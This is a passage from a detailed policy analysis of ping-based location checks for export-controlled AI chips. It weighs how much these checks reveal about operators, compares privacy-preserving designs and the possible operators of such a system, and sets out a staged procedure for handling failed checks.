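Placing landmarks closer to chips would make location checks harder to cheat but also more revealing. Avellar and Grunewald want landmarks in or near the main data-centre hubs. IAPS considers placing several in each city of interest, which would make most locations harder to fake but would cost significantly more and give attackers more landmarks to take over. IAPS adds that so many landmarks might allow verification of individual data centres, and concedes in a footnote that such fine detail may have drawbacks for privacy and sensitive data.

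Burga's assurance also doesn't account for competitors or spies, who would be satisfied with a good guess. The circle around a landmark covers everywhere the chip could be, because a regulator needs to rule places out. In IAPS's Tokyo example, the circle around Osaka reaches Russia, but an observer who knew that Tokyo data centres usually take about 9.3 ms to answer Osaka could guess Tokyo from the same reading. Other cities might have similar response times, but readings from several landmarks would rule some of them out.

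Location guesses based on response times have had a median error as low as 10 km for ordinary computers. A record that certifies only "within 300 km" may therefore reveal a much more precise location if it includes the raw response times. If the record contains only "passed", an outsider can guess the location only from the rule itself.

### What power and activity data reveal

Burga also said that a check would reveal nothing about what is happening inside the chip, and this claim is better supported. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* similarly says that a delay-based check can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data. This matters because telemetry, unlike a location reading, can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing.

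Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard: processor and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of its server. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs of AI training, inference (running a finished model) and other software on nine models of GPU.

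A classifier trained on the readings could tell with 98.2 per cent accuracy whether a chip was training a model. Always answering "training" would have been right for about 62 per cent of the runs. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. It did nearly as well with only five seconds of data, or 45 numbers.

Rahman and Tajdari call these readings privacy-preserving because they don't include the model, its training data or its settings. An operator might disagree, because a competitor who knew that 20,000 chips had switched from serving customers to training could infer that a new model was on the way.

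Power use alone can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million samples a second. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. Cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256 made little difference.

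The main sign of training was the step that updates the model, which inference doesn't have. This step mostly moves data through memory, so its power signal is quieter than that of the calculations before it.

Power use can also give clues about which model is running. In *Energon* (2025), researchers recorded the power use of an Nvidia A40, another data-centre GPU, for 120 seconds while it ran transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The traces differed with the size of the model, including its number of layers. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's architecture and weights, the numbers it learns in training.

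An observer might be able to detect AI training without access to individual chips. Training alternates between heavy computation and communication about once a second, so the power use of a whole data centre can rise and fall regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a facility's power supply that took at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. They have not tried it on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger it. But the power swings in real data centres are large enough that grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem.

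There is less evidence about what network traffic reveals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that communication patterns between the chips in a server could help classify its activity, but cautions that the patterns may not distinguish training from inference well because both divide work among chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that would log random samples of all the data entering and leaving the chips. Those samples could expose the work itself unless the operator encrypted the data.

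In a bare location check, the landmark receives only a signature and an internet address, and measures how long the chip takes to respond. A busy chip might take slightly longer to sign, so response times could in theory indicate how busy the chip is. None of these experiments tested that, and ordinary variation in network delay would probably hide the difference.

The protection disappears if the same software handles both kinds of data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gathers telemetry, and Nvidia also uses it to verify where chips are. The Center for AI Safety argues that location reporting must be feasible because chips already transmit a huge amount of data about temperature and power. That is a reasonable argument about feasibility, but temperature and power are two of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. An operator who agrees to a location check should find out what other data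 the software sends.

### What outsiders can already see

For the largest data centres, a location check would add little to what is already public. Epoch AI covers 96 sites and estimates that they hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The largest by computing power, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, is already known to be in Memphis and has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s.

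Epoch AI estimates the size of a site largely from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, its researchers counted seven cooling towers in an aerial image, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this they calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. Epoch AI uses the cooling capacity to work out how much power the computers can use, and from that roughly how many chips the building holds.

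Outsiders can also often see an expansion coming long before the new chips are first pinged. Satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, and permits may list buildings that don't exist yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells access to a model of data-centre activity based partly on satellite images.

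The location records would still be more exact than Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI finds that its estimate of a site's computing power supply is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Even if it knew which chips were inside, a site it estimated to hold 100,000 could easily hold 75,000 or 135,000. Signed replies joined to a registry would give the number of working chips and the hour each first came online, whereas satellite images can't show that half the chips in a finished building are switched off.

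Smaller operators have more privacy to lose, because less is publicly known about them. Epoch AI says its list misses many data centres below 100 MW, though some of these still appear in public records. Globaia, a website that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists the street address, owner and user of a 17.3 MW site in Atlanta, along with its 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At the same rate, a 100 MW site could hold about 70,000 chips, and Johor Compute's 5,000 chips would need only about 7 MW. Satellite analysts might miss a company of that size, but a location log would include every one of its chips.

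Tenants of shared buildings would also lose some privacy. An image of the roof shows the cooling for the whole building, but not how the tenants divide the space. If four cloud companies rented space in one data centre, someone who matched the location readings to a registry could see how many chips each company had and which company was growing, which even the landlord might know only roughly.

Location checks pose the greatest risk to government and military sites, because their existence may itself be secret. The log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*n*) measure doesn't capture this risk, since it assumes the right facility is already on the observer's list. If 500 signed replies come from an area where the observer knows of no data centre, they reveal that there is one, and a registry entry naming a defence contractor would suggest whose it is.

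A secret site could avoid pings by staying off the internet, as many sensitive facilities do. The Center for AI Safety says the bill allows this by letting companies use periodic on-site audits instead. But an auditor has to visit the building and write down what is in it, which creates a more detailed record than pings would. If the registry also marks those chips as exempt from online checks, it reveals which owners have something to hide.

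## Designing a check that reveals less

A location check can show that chips are outside China without keeping most of the information it collects. Its designer has to decide what the landmark server records, how close the landmarks are to the chips, how many chips the landmarks query and how often. More ambitious designs also change who measures the distance and whether the chip has to identify itself.

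### Recording the verdict instead of the time

The simplest way to reveal less is to record only a pass or a fail. The landmark still times the chip's reply, but it discards the time after comparing it with the limit. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for hardware that would act on a failed check by itself, describes landmark schemes and Nvidia's telemetry software as reporting only whether a chip is inside its authorised region. But the server behind such a report has still measured a delay, so privacy depends on whether anyone stores that measurement.

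Stored delays can reveal more as they accumulate. Suppose a chip is 50 km from a landmark and its replies take 1 to 6 ms longer than the distance requires, depending on the week. A typical reading puts the chip within 400 km of the landmark, but the shortest delay recorded that year puts it within 150 km, and anyone with the log can find it. They can also apply a calibration curve developed after the readings were taken.

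Someone who stole the log might be able to locate the chip without any geometry, using little more than a few rented servers. They could rent one in each data centre around Johor Bahru, exchange pings with the same landmarks and see which building's times best matched the log. This attack is an inference and has not been tested.

A pass-or-fail log prevents all of this if it records only one overall verdict. If it records a separate pass for each of five landmarks, along with their distance limits, anyone who reads it can still draw the five circles and find where they overlap. Even a single verdict protects the operator only from people who read the log later, such as BIS or a hacker, because whoever runs a landmark can still see the delay during the check.

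If the record keeps only passes and failures, enforcers can't check old results. A physically impossible reply time showed Alpay and Alpay that a landmark's position had been recorded wrongly, and a list of passes would have hidden the mistake. If Commerce restricts another country, it can't re-examine last month's readings. It also can't see that a chip has moved from Kuala Lumpur to Penang if both places pass. One compromise is to round each delay up to the next 5 ms before storing it. The distance limit remains valid and a large move would still show, but the record distinguishes distances only in steps of 500 km.

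### Distant landmarks and deliberate delays

Pass-or-fail recording relies on the landmark's operator to discard the measurement. Using fewer and more distant landmarks instead limits what the operator can measure. Alpay and Alpay located a server much less precisely when the nearest landmark was farther away. For a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, a landmark in Singapore is near enough to rule out China, so Kuala Lumpur doesn't need its own.

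Gdansk needs a nearby landmark because Russia is so close. Elsewhere, the main drawback of a distant landmark is more false alarms, since longer routes tend to add more excess delay. A small network also has less protection against a landmark that is faulty or that an attacker controls.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device could blur the reading by delaying its replies until the measurement only just confirms that it is in the expected region. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a local landmark in 1 ms and the rule allows 10 ms. If the chip waits 8 ms before answering, the total of 9 ms shows only that it is within 900 km of the landmark.

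The chip has to choose its delays carefully. If it waits a random time between 0 and 8 ms, and the landmark keeps the shortest of 20 replies, the shortest wait will average

$$\frac{8}{21} \approx 0.4 \text{ ms}$$

which blurs the location by only about 40 km. A constant wait of 8 ms doesn't work well either when several landmarks ask. Subtracting one landmark's reading from another's cancels the wait, and the differences can still narrow down the location. It would be safer for the chip to measure each round trip first and then pad every reply to the same total, such as 9 ms.

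Padding can't help a smuggler pass an exclusion check. But in this example it leaves only 1 ms for congestion, so chips that are where they should be would fail more often. Padding would also prevent the landmark from detecting that a chip had moved within the region.

### Asking fewer chips, less often

A regulator can also check a random sample. If *m* of an operator's *N* chips are missing and the regulator checks *s* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is approximately

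$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^s$$

If 100 chips are missing from a fleet of 10,000, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Four weekly samples have a 98 per cent chance. If only one chip is missing, a weekly sample of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting the bulk smuggling that worries Congress than the theft of single chips. The regulator has to choose the chips at the last moment, because an operator who knew the list could sell every chip that wasn't on it.

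Checking only a sample of chips can still reveal the size of an operator's fleet. Two random samples of 100 from a fleet of 10,000 will share one chip on average, and an observer with many samples can use the overlaps to estimate the fleet's size, as biologists do when they tag and recapture fish. If the regulator always samples 1 per cent of the fleet, the observer can simply multiply the sample size by 100. Using the same sample size for every operator prevents this, and deleting the identifiers soon after each check makes the overlaps harder to count.

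Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, a physical kind of sampling. BIS would see a chip arrive at an embassy but learn nothing about the site's outages or internet connections. They rate the method highly effective but "relatively invasive". BIS could lend the owner a replacement while the chip was away. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

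Less frequent checks reveal fewer short outages, but they also detect a missing chip later. If someone unplugs a chip at a random moment, 3.5 days will pass on average before it misses a weekly check, and by then it could have been shipped from Johor to Shenzhen. An hourly check would help only if somebody were ready to stop the shipment within hours.

### Deleting records and adding them up

The operator of the check could delete each response time within seconds unless the chip fails. It could keep records of passes for a few weeks and records of failures until somebody has explained them. Storing the response time makes sense only for failures, because a company will need it to dispute the result. However, among chips whose owners report their locations honestly, those near restricted borders will probably fail most often, so the log will hold the most precise data about them.

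Aggregated reports leave out results for individual chips. A company might tell BIS that 9,994 of its 10,000 chips passed in March. BIS would not learn which six failed until it asked, but it could subtract one month's total from the next to see how fast the company was growing. Combining the reports of all operators in a country would hide each company's growth, but BIS would then not know which company to ask about the failures.

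Routine location checks reveal the least to the government if companies report only suspected problems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act would work this way, with companies holding the location data and notifying the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects operators from routine monitoring by the government, but not by the company that holds the data.

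### A year of weekly checks on 10,000 chips

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, replaces none of them and has them all checked weekly for a year. A full log stores each chip's identifier, internet address and shortest response time to each of five landmarks. A pass-or-fail log stores only the identifier, the week and an overall verdict. A sampled log stores the same details for 100 random chips a week.

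| | Full log | Pass-or-fail log | Sampled log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip checks on record | 520,000 | 520,000 | 5,200 |
| Response times on record | 2.6 million | None | None |
| Different chips that appear | 10,000 | 10,000 | About 4,100 |
| Can someone compute a finer location later? | Yes | No | No |
| What it reveals about fleet size | Exact number | Exact number | Good estimate |
| Chance of detecting 100 missing chips in one week | 100% | 100% | 63% |
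| Chance of detecting one missing chip within a year | 100% | 100% | 41% |

The detection rates assume that a missing chip always fails its check. If so, switching from the full log to the pass-or-fail log removes 2.6 million response times without letting any missing chip go undetected, which makes it the easiest choice to defend. But the pass-or-fail log still lists every chip every week, so it reveals the fleet's size and growth as exactly as the full log does.

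Deleting entries after four weeks would leave 40,000 checks in the pass-or-fail log and 400 in the sampled one. Those 400 would include about six repeat appearances, enough for only a rough estimate of the fleet's size.

### Letting the chip measure its own distance

Every design so far sends the response time, blurred or not, to a landmark that knows which chip is answering. In their 2025 paper on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, Petrie and colleagues describe a way to separate the response time from the chip's identity. The device contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and times the landmark's answer on its own clock. It then calculates its maximum distance from the landmark, compares that with the permitted area and signs a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area".

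The landmark then receives a request from an unidentified device, and the authority receives a signed statement that doesn't include the distance. The authority can still match the signature to a registry, so it knows which chips have passed. The separation is imperfect because the request reaches the landmark from an internet address. A relay would hide the address but add delay.

The main drawback of having the chip do the timing is that the regulator has to trust a clock in the owner's hands, which the owner has a reason to slow. When the landmark does the timing, the chip only has to keep its key secret. In the IAPS example, a message takes about 48 ms to travel from Shanghai to Osaka and back. If the clock of a chip in Shanghai ran at a sixth of its proper speed, the chip would measure 8 ms, calculate that it was within about 800 km of Osaka and certify that it was outside China.

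The owner could also build a false landmark. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that someone with a private data centre could imitate all the Google servers a chip contacts, so that the chip would wrongly calculate that it was 5 ms from one of them. The chip can guard against this by authenticating the servers' replies. Best says a security processor like his company's could include these timing measurements in the chip's start-up process. Checking at start-up makes sense because it is hard to ship an AI server to another country without switching it off.

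FlexHEG hardware is meant to solve the trust problem by putting the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and sign statements about the chip. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could also destroy the chip. Regulators and owners would both have to trust the enclosure, the processor's software and the factories that made them, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source.

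This hardware was still a proposal in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues wrote that several technical problems remained and that early versions might have to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in under two years, then retrofitted to existing chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed location hardware with strong tamper resistance as needing research, and software-based delay checks as feasible in the near term. It added that published research had not yet addressed how much routing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

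Existing secure hardware is only a partial substitute. Nvidia chips already have protected areas for confidential computing, which hides customers' data even from the cloud company, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that designers did not intend the physical security of these areas to withstand an untrusted owner. A stronger enclosure would have to let out heat from a chip that draws hundreds of watts. It would also need a very low rate of false alarms, since a cluster may contain thousands of enclosures.

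There is also a political weakness. Petrie and colleagues note that an authority could refuse to answer devices that don't identify themselves. Owners would then stay anonymous to the landmarks only as long as the authority allowed it.

### Proving that a chip is genuine without saying which one

Ordinary attestation identifies the chip, because each chip signs with its own key. In an older method of hiding the chip's identity, a third party called a privacy certificate authority checks the device and certifies a separate key for it to use. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) calls this authority a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck.

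Direct anonymous attestation does not need that third party. The manufacturer gives each genuine device a credential. When the device signs a message, it includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the device holds a valid credential without revealing anything else. The recipient learns that a genuine device signed the message, but not which one.

The technique is well established in trusted platform modules (TPMs), the small security chips in many computers. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) says that an industry group has standardised it and that TPMs have offered it since version 1.2. In 2020, researchers were still working on versions that could resist quantum computers. The leading proposals for AI chips use ordinary signatures, so a chipmaker would have to add anonymous ones.

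Nobody can match a fully anonymous reply to a registry, which is a serious drawback for export control. Suppose BIS has licensed 10,000 chips to Johor Compute and receives 9,900 valid anonymous replies. BIS knows that 100 chips haven't replied, but not which ones, so if someone reports a particular chip missing, BIS can't check whether that chip replied. If several companies reply anonymously, BIS can't even tell whose chips are missing. Johor Compute could also sell 100 chips to a buyer in Shenzhen and borrow 100 genuine ones from a neighbour to make up the number.

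In direct anonymous attestation, a device can sign under a label called a basename, and anyone can tell whether two signatures under the same label came from the same device. If BIS used a new label each week, no chip could be counted twice in one week, but BIS could not follow a chip from one week to the next.

A chipmaker could go further and issue a separate group of credentials for each buyer. BIS would then see that 9,900 of Johor Compute's chips had answered and could ask the company to identify the other 100. It would also be useless to borrow a neighbour's chips, since they would belong to a different group. BIS would still learn the size of each fleet, and it would have to rely on Johor Compute, at least at first, to say which chips were missing.

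### Proving a location without revealing it

A chip's owner could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the chip's coordinates lie inside Malaysia without disclosing them. But the proof shows only that the calculation is correct, so an owner who enters false coordinates can still produce a valid proof. The coordinates therefore have to come from a trusted measurement. If a landmark supplies that measurement, whoever runs the landmark already knows roughly where the chip is, even though the proof hides the coordinates from BIS.

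The calculations take little time. In *Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026), mobile devices took 42 to 125 ms to generate a proof. At 125 ms each, one such device would need about 21 minutes a week to generate proofs for 10,000 chips. The chip would have to generate the proof after the timed exchange with the landmark, because adding 125 ms to that exchange would add 12,500 km to the distance limit.

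Irregular borders make the proofs harder. In *Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) divided a 2 km by 2 km area of Beijing into a grid and tested whether a point lay inside each of 1,052 overlapping zones. Their simpler method stores whether each square is in the zone. Their best method stores the distance to each zone's boundary at the corners of the squares and estimates the distance in between.

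With a 16 by 16 grid, the distance method classified about 61 per cent of the points correctly for every zone, compared with about 1 per cent for a yes-or-no method based on how much of each square a zone covered. Its proofs took about 1.4 times as long to verify. Finer grids were more accurate, but the time needed to generate a proof rose steeply. An export check would have far fewer boundaries and could use a simple line drawn well outside China, so a coarse grid might be enough except near a border. Lee and colleagues used an unoptimised research prototype and did not analyse whether it leaked private information.

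At a leading security conference in 2025, Ernstberger and colleagues presented location proofs that handle floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store coordinates. The Technical University of Munich (2025) says others could reuse the method to verify physical measurements, which a location check would need to do.

Girish, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Private Proofs of When and Where*, tackle the harder problem of proving that the location itself is true, using the example of a GPU running in a US data centre. In their scheme, several verifiers send timed challenges that cover every place the device might be. The device encrypts its real answer and sends dummy messages timed to look like answers from all the other places. It also commits to its encryption key at the start, so it can't change its answer later.

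The result is a sealed record of where the device was. Its owner can later open the record or prove something about it, such as that the device was inside a permitted region. This would suit export control well, because an operator could make a sealed record every week and open one only if BIS had grounds to investigate.

But the scheme is theoretical and assumes perfectly synchronised clocks and instantaneous computing. A version that uses ordinary signals is secure only against a single cheat. Resisting several cheats working together from different places generally requires quantum hardware in the device being checked, and even then the proof shows only that at least one of them was in the right place. A smuggler who had extracted a chip's key and left an accomplice in Singapore would be cheating in this way.

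The privacy guarantee also holds only if verifiers follow the rules. A dishonest verifier could aim a signal at one location and see whether anything answered. Girish and colleagues suspect this problem can be fixed for schemes that use only broadcast signals, but have not proved it.

### Asking the neighbours

Neighbour-based checks such as Mark Tehranipoor's, in which machines ping one another, don't measure position. Petrie and colleagues describe how an operator could similarly use flexHEGs to prove that all the chips it bought for a data centre are still networked together. An outsider could learn only that the group is complete, without receiving positions or response times.

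Since a smuggler could move the whole group, at least one machine needs an outside check. Suppose one server in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 ms, which puts it within 500 km. If the other machines each answer that server within 2 ms, they are within 200 km of it and so within 700 km of Singapore. That rules out China for all 10,000 chips, although the landmark has timed only one machine.

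The server that times its neighbours belongs to the operator, so it needs the same trustworthy clock as a chip that measures its own distance. Data centres that serve several customers may also object to machines contacting each other across the barriers between customers.

Repairs are another difficulty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists as open questions how to confirm remotely that a fixed group of chips is intact and how to replace broken ones securely. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a group of 10,000 chips would lose nearly one a week. Someone would have to approve each replacement, and the list of approvals would become a maintenance record for the site.

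## Who runs the check, who sees the records, and what follows a doubtful result

Even if a location check records very little, somebody has to run the landmark servers, keep the registry and decide what to do when a chip fails the check. Nvidia has begun to do this work itself outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 30 November that non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are. AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026) adds that the software already runs on more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia plans on-site checks after shipment.

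It is less clear what the neoclouds will have to disclose. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports that the tool is meant to verify the identity and location of the chips' users. That would reveal much more than a GPU's location, because a neocloud's users are its customers, and Nvidia also sells chips to the neocloud's competitors.

### Four possible operators

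The table compares Nvidia's position with the alternatives. The last column assumes that governments have their usual powers to inspect and subpoena business records.

| Who runs the check | Who learns where the chips are | Conflict of interest | Who could demand the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The designer, for all its customers | Exposing a buyer costs it sales | BIS, US courts, Congress, and governments of other countries where it operates |
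| Exporter or owner | Each company, for the chips it sold or owns | It reports on itself or its own customers | BIS and the authorities in its home country |
| BIS | The US government | No sales to lose, but its parent department also promotes exports | Congress, US courts and other US agencies |
| Certified third party | The third party, for every company it serves | It may want to please whoever pays it | BIS, as a condition of certification, and courts where it keeps its records |

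The chip designer has the strongest technical case for running the check, because only it can easily put keys in the chips and update their firmware. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it also set up the landmark network. But a designer such as Nvidia would then be looking for wrongdoing among its own customers. Megaspeed, which is now on the Entity List, was an Nvidia partner.

Liability law makes this conflict worse. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they know that the distributor intends to divert them. A designer that watches every chip would often have such knowledge. It is not allowed to deliberately avoid learning about a suspicious sale, but it would still have a reason to prefer a coarse check and a lenient pass mark.

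Leaving the check to exporters and owners spreads the data among many companies, so no single database would show where everyone's chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents this reliance on companies as a strength of the Chip Security Act. It works for companies with a reputation to protect, but a shell company won't report that it has sold its chips, and it can't once it has dissolved.

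BIS has no customers to protect, but it is short of staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald say even that would not fully close its resource gap. Even the higher cost estimates for a worldwide network of landmark servers come to less than 3 per cent of that sum a year. Investigating the chips that failed the check would take far more work than running the servers. A foreign operator might also object more to sending data straight to the US government than to sending it to a supplier it already deals with.

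### What the CSET study recommends

In a September 2026 study of location checks, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET favour the fourth option. To avoid conflicts of interest, they want a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers and the servers that report results.

They separate this from the question of who must report a chip that is in the wrong place. A chip may change hands several times before it reaches an operator, and each company can assume that another is keeping track. CSET therefore wants a single entity to remain responsible for knowing where each chip should be and verifying its location. That entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

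Central reporting works even if a shell company vanishes, but it puts every operator's locations in one place. Splitting the records would reduce the risk this creates. The company that runs the landmarks could hold only chip identifiers, permitted regions and results, while a separate registry linked the identifiers to owners and addresses. Staff would match the two only for chips that failed the check. CSET's recommendations allow this split because they do not require the body responsible for reporting to run the servers.

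The study also compares methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), listed five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, ping-based checks and "topology-based" methods, which infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

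Avellar and Grunewald judge mail-in inspections less harshly, rating their own version, the random return request, as highly effective. The disagreement may depend on whether the embassy only reads the serial number or also checks the chip's cryptographic key.

CSET suggests that BIS start by letting each company choose its method, then either mandate the best methods after a testing period or keep the choice open. Feldgoise told Tavenner that any method a company chose should meet all four criteria. That requirement would be stricter than the bill, which also accepts company attestations.

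The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and compared how many diverted chips each method would detect for its cost. Physical inspections did not beat ping-based checks in any of them, so the result is unlikely to depend on a single assumption about prices. But a failed ping is only a lead, and someone usually has to visit the building to get evidence, which is why CSET would keep some inspections.

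The team is lukewarm about location checks. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary by Mark Dalton for the R Street Institute, draws several shortcomings of location checks from CSET's study. Not every chip covered by export controls has the secure area needed to sign a reply. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option, while building it into the hardware is the most secure but doesn't help with chips already in use. CSET chose firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, as a compromise. Chips can also lose their connection for innocent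 reasons, and Dalton adds that a smuggler could put chips where the location estimate is ambiguous.

Having a third party run the checks would create other problems. Avellar and Grunewald point out that no system for accrediting export auditors exists yet. GeoComply's sales page, *Location verification for export controls*, advertises risk thresholds and escalation steps that clients can configure to suit their compliance policies and regulators' expectations. If the exporter is the client, it could choose a threshold that rarely triggers escalation, so BIS would need to set the thresholds itself. A vendor paid per check, by contrast, would have an incentive to recommend unnecessary checks.

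The landmarks would also attract attackers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who took over a landmark could falsify its timings directly. Dalton worries about attacks that flood the servers with traffic or delay messages on the network. Such an attack could help a smuggler even if the smuggled chips still failed the check, because thousands of lawful chips could fail on the same day and make the smuggled ones hard to pick out.

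### How many alarms would be false?

Even without an attack, most alarms could be false. The following figures are an illustration. Suppose a check covers one million chips, wrongly fails 1 per cent of those that are where they should be, and catches every diverted chip. If smugglers have diverted 1,000 of the million, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 999{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

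The other 91 per cent are 9,990 chips whose owners have done nothing wrong.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common diversion is. If smugglers had taken 50,000 of the million chips, 84 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The true share of chips diverted is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. But many of those chips left before any check existed and may never run the software, so diversion could be much less common among newly enrolled chips.

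An error rate of 1 per cent is also fairly optimistic. Sheng and colleagues found a rate of 5 per cent in their largest US test, and at that rate the check would wrongly flag nearly 50,000 chips.

The number of operators affected depends on whether the false alarms are scattered or concentrated. Suppose 1,000 operators have 1,000 chips each, and 20 of them have each sold 50 chips to smugglers. Of the 9,990 false alarms, 5,000 come from five lawful operators whose internet traffic takes such a long route that all their chips fail every check. Brief network delays cause the other 4,990, which are scattered at random among everyone else's chips. Although only 1 per cent of lawful chips fail, about 974 of the 980 lawful operators have at least one failure. If BIS wrote to the owner of every chip that failed, it would write to nearly every operator.

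### A procedure in stages

The regulator could avoid sending most of those letters by asking for more information only when a cheaper test had failed to settle the matter. The next table shows the lawful operators in the illustration at each stage of the sequence that Avellar and Grunewald recommend, with repeated readings and a query to the owner added.

| Stage | What the operator newly discloses | Who needs to see it | Lawful operators affected, out of 980 |
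|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse check | A signature and a response time for each chip | Landmark operator | 980 |
| Repeated readings over several days | More response times for the chips that failed | Landmark operator | About 974 |
| Query to the owner | Network routes, or repair and sale records, for those chips | Third party, then BIS if the answer is inadequate | 5 |
| Video inspection | Server room, rack labels and some serial numbers | Accredited auditor | 1 |
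| On-site inspection | Rack map, inventory records and photographs | BIS or accredited auditor | 1 at most |

Repeating the check is the main way to resolve a doubtful result. A chip that fails by chance half a per cent of the time has about a one in eight million chance of failing three independent checks in a row, so repetition almost certainly eliminates the scattered false alarms. It requires no effort from the operators, who need not even know about it. The readings must be far enough apart for the cause of the delay to pass, because three pings during the same network fault are not independent.

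The five operators with bad routes fail every check, so someone has to ask them why. All the chips at a site fail together, so one inquiry covers a thousand chips, and installing a landmark nearby may fix the problem. For the last two rows, we assume that four of the five operators can explain the failures with network records and that the fifth has to show its server room on video.

All 20 dishonest operators also reach the query stage, since their 50 missing chips keep failing the check. Some may send forged repair records, so the owner's answer isn't enough when many chips are missing. An auditor could ask the owner to connect the supposedly repaired chips and have them sign a fresh reply.

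When a large group of chips stops responding, it would make sense to go straight to the query instead of waiting for repeated readings, even though the cause will usually be a power cut or maintenance. If 500 chips in Johor stop responding within an hour, they may be in crates on their way to the port, and another week of pings would give the smuggler a week's head start. Waiting a few more days makes little difference when a chip is already responding from Shenzhen.

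The procedure also needs a rule about who learns of a failure first. The landmark operator could tell the owner at once and tell BIS only after the repeat readings were done and the owner's time to reply had passed. That would fit the grace period in the House committee's version of the bill. It would also warn a guilty owner, though a company that had just sold 50 chips to smugglers would presumably already expect questions about them.

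### What inspectors see

Each later stage reveals much more about the operator. A timing check needs no access to the building, but before an on-site inspection, Avellar and Grunewald would have the company submit its export licence, shipping logs, rack map, serial numbers and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. The inspector would then write a report for BIS listing the chips found, any discrepancies and proposed corrections. That is a lot for a lawful operator to hand over just because its traffic takes a detour through another country.

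Video falls between the two. In one version, fixed cameras watch the chips continuously. Each camera signs its footage with a key stored in its hardware and stands in view of another camera, which records anyone who tampers with it. In the other version, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code, to guard against pre-recorded or AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald rate both versions as moderately effective.

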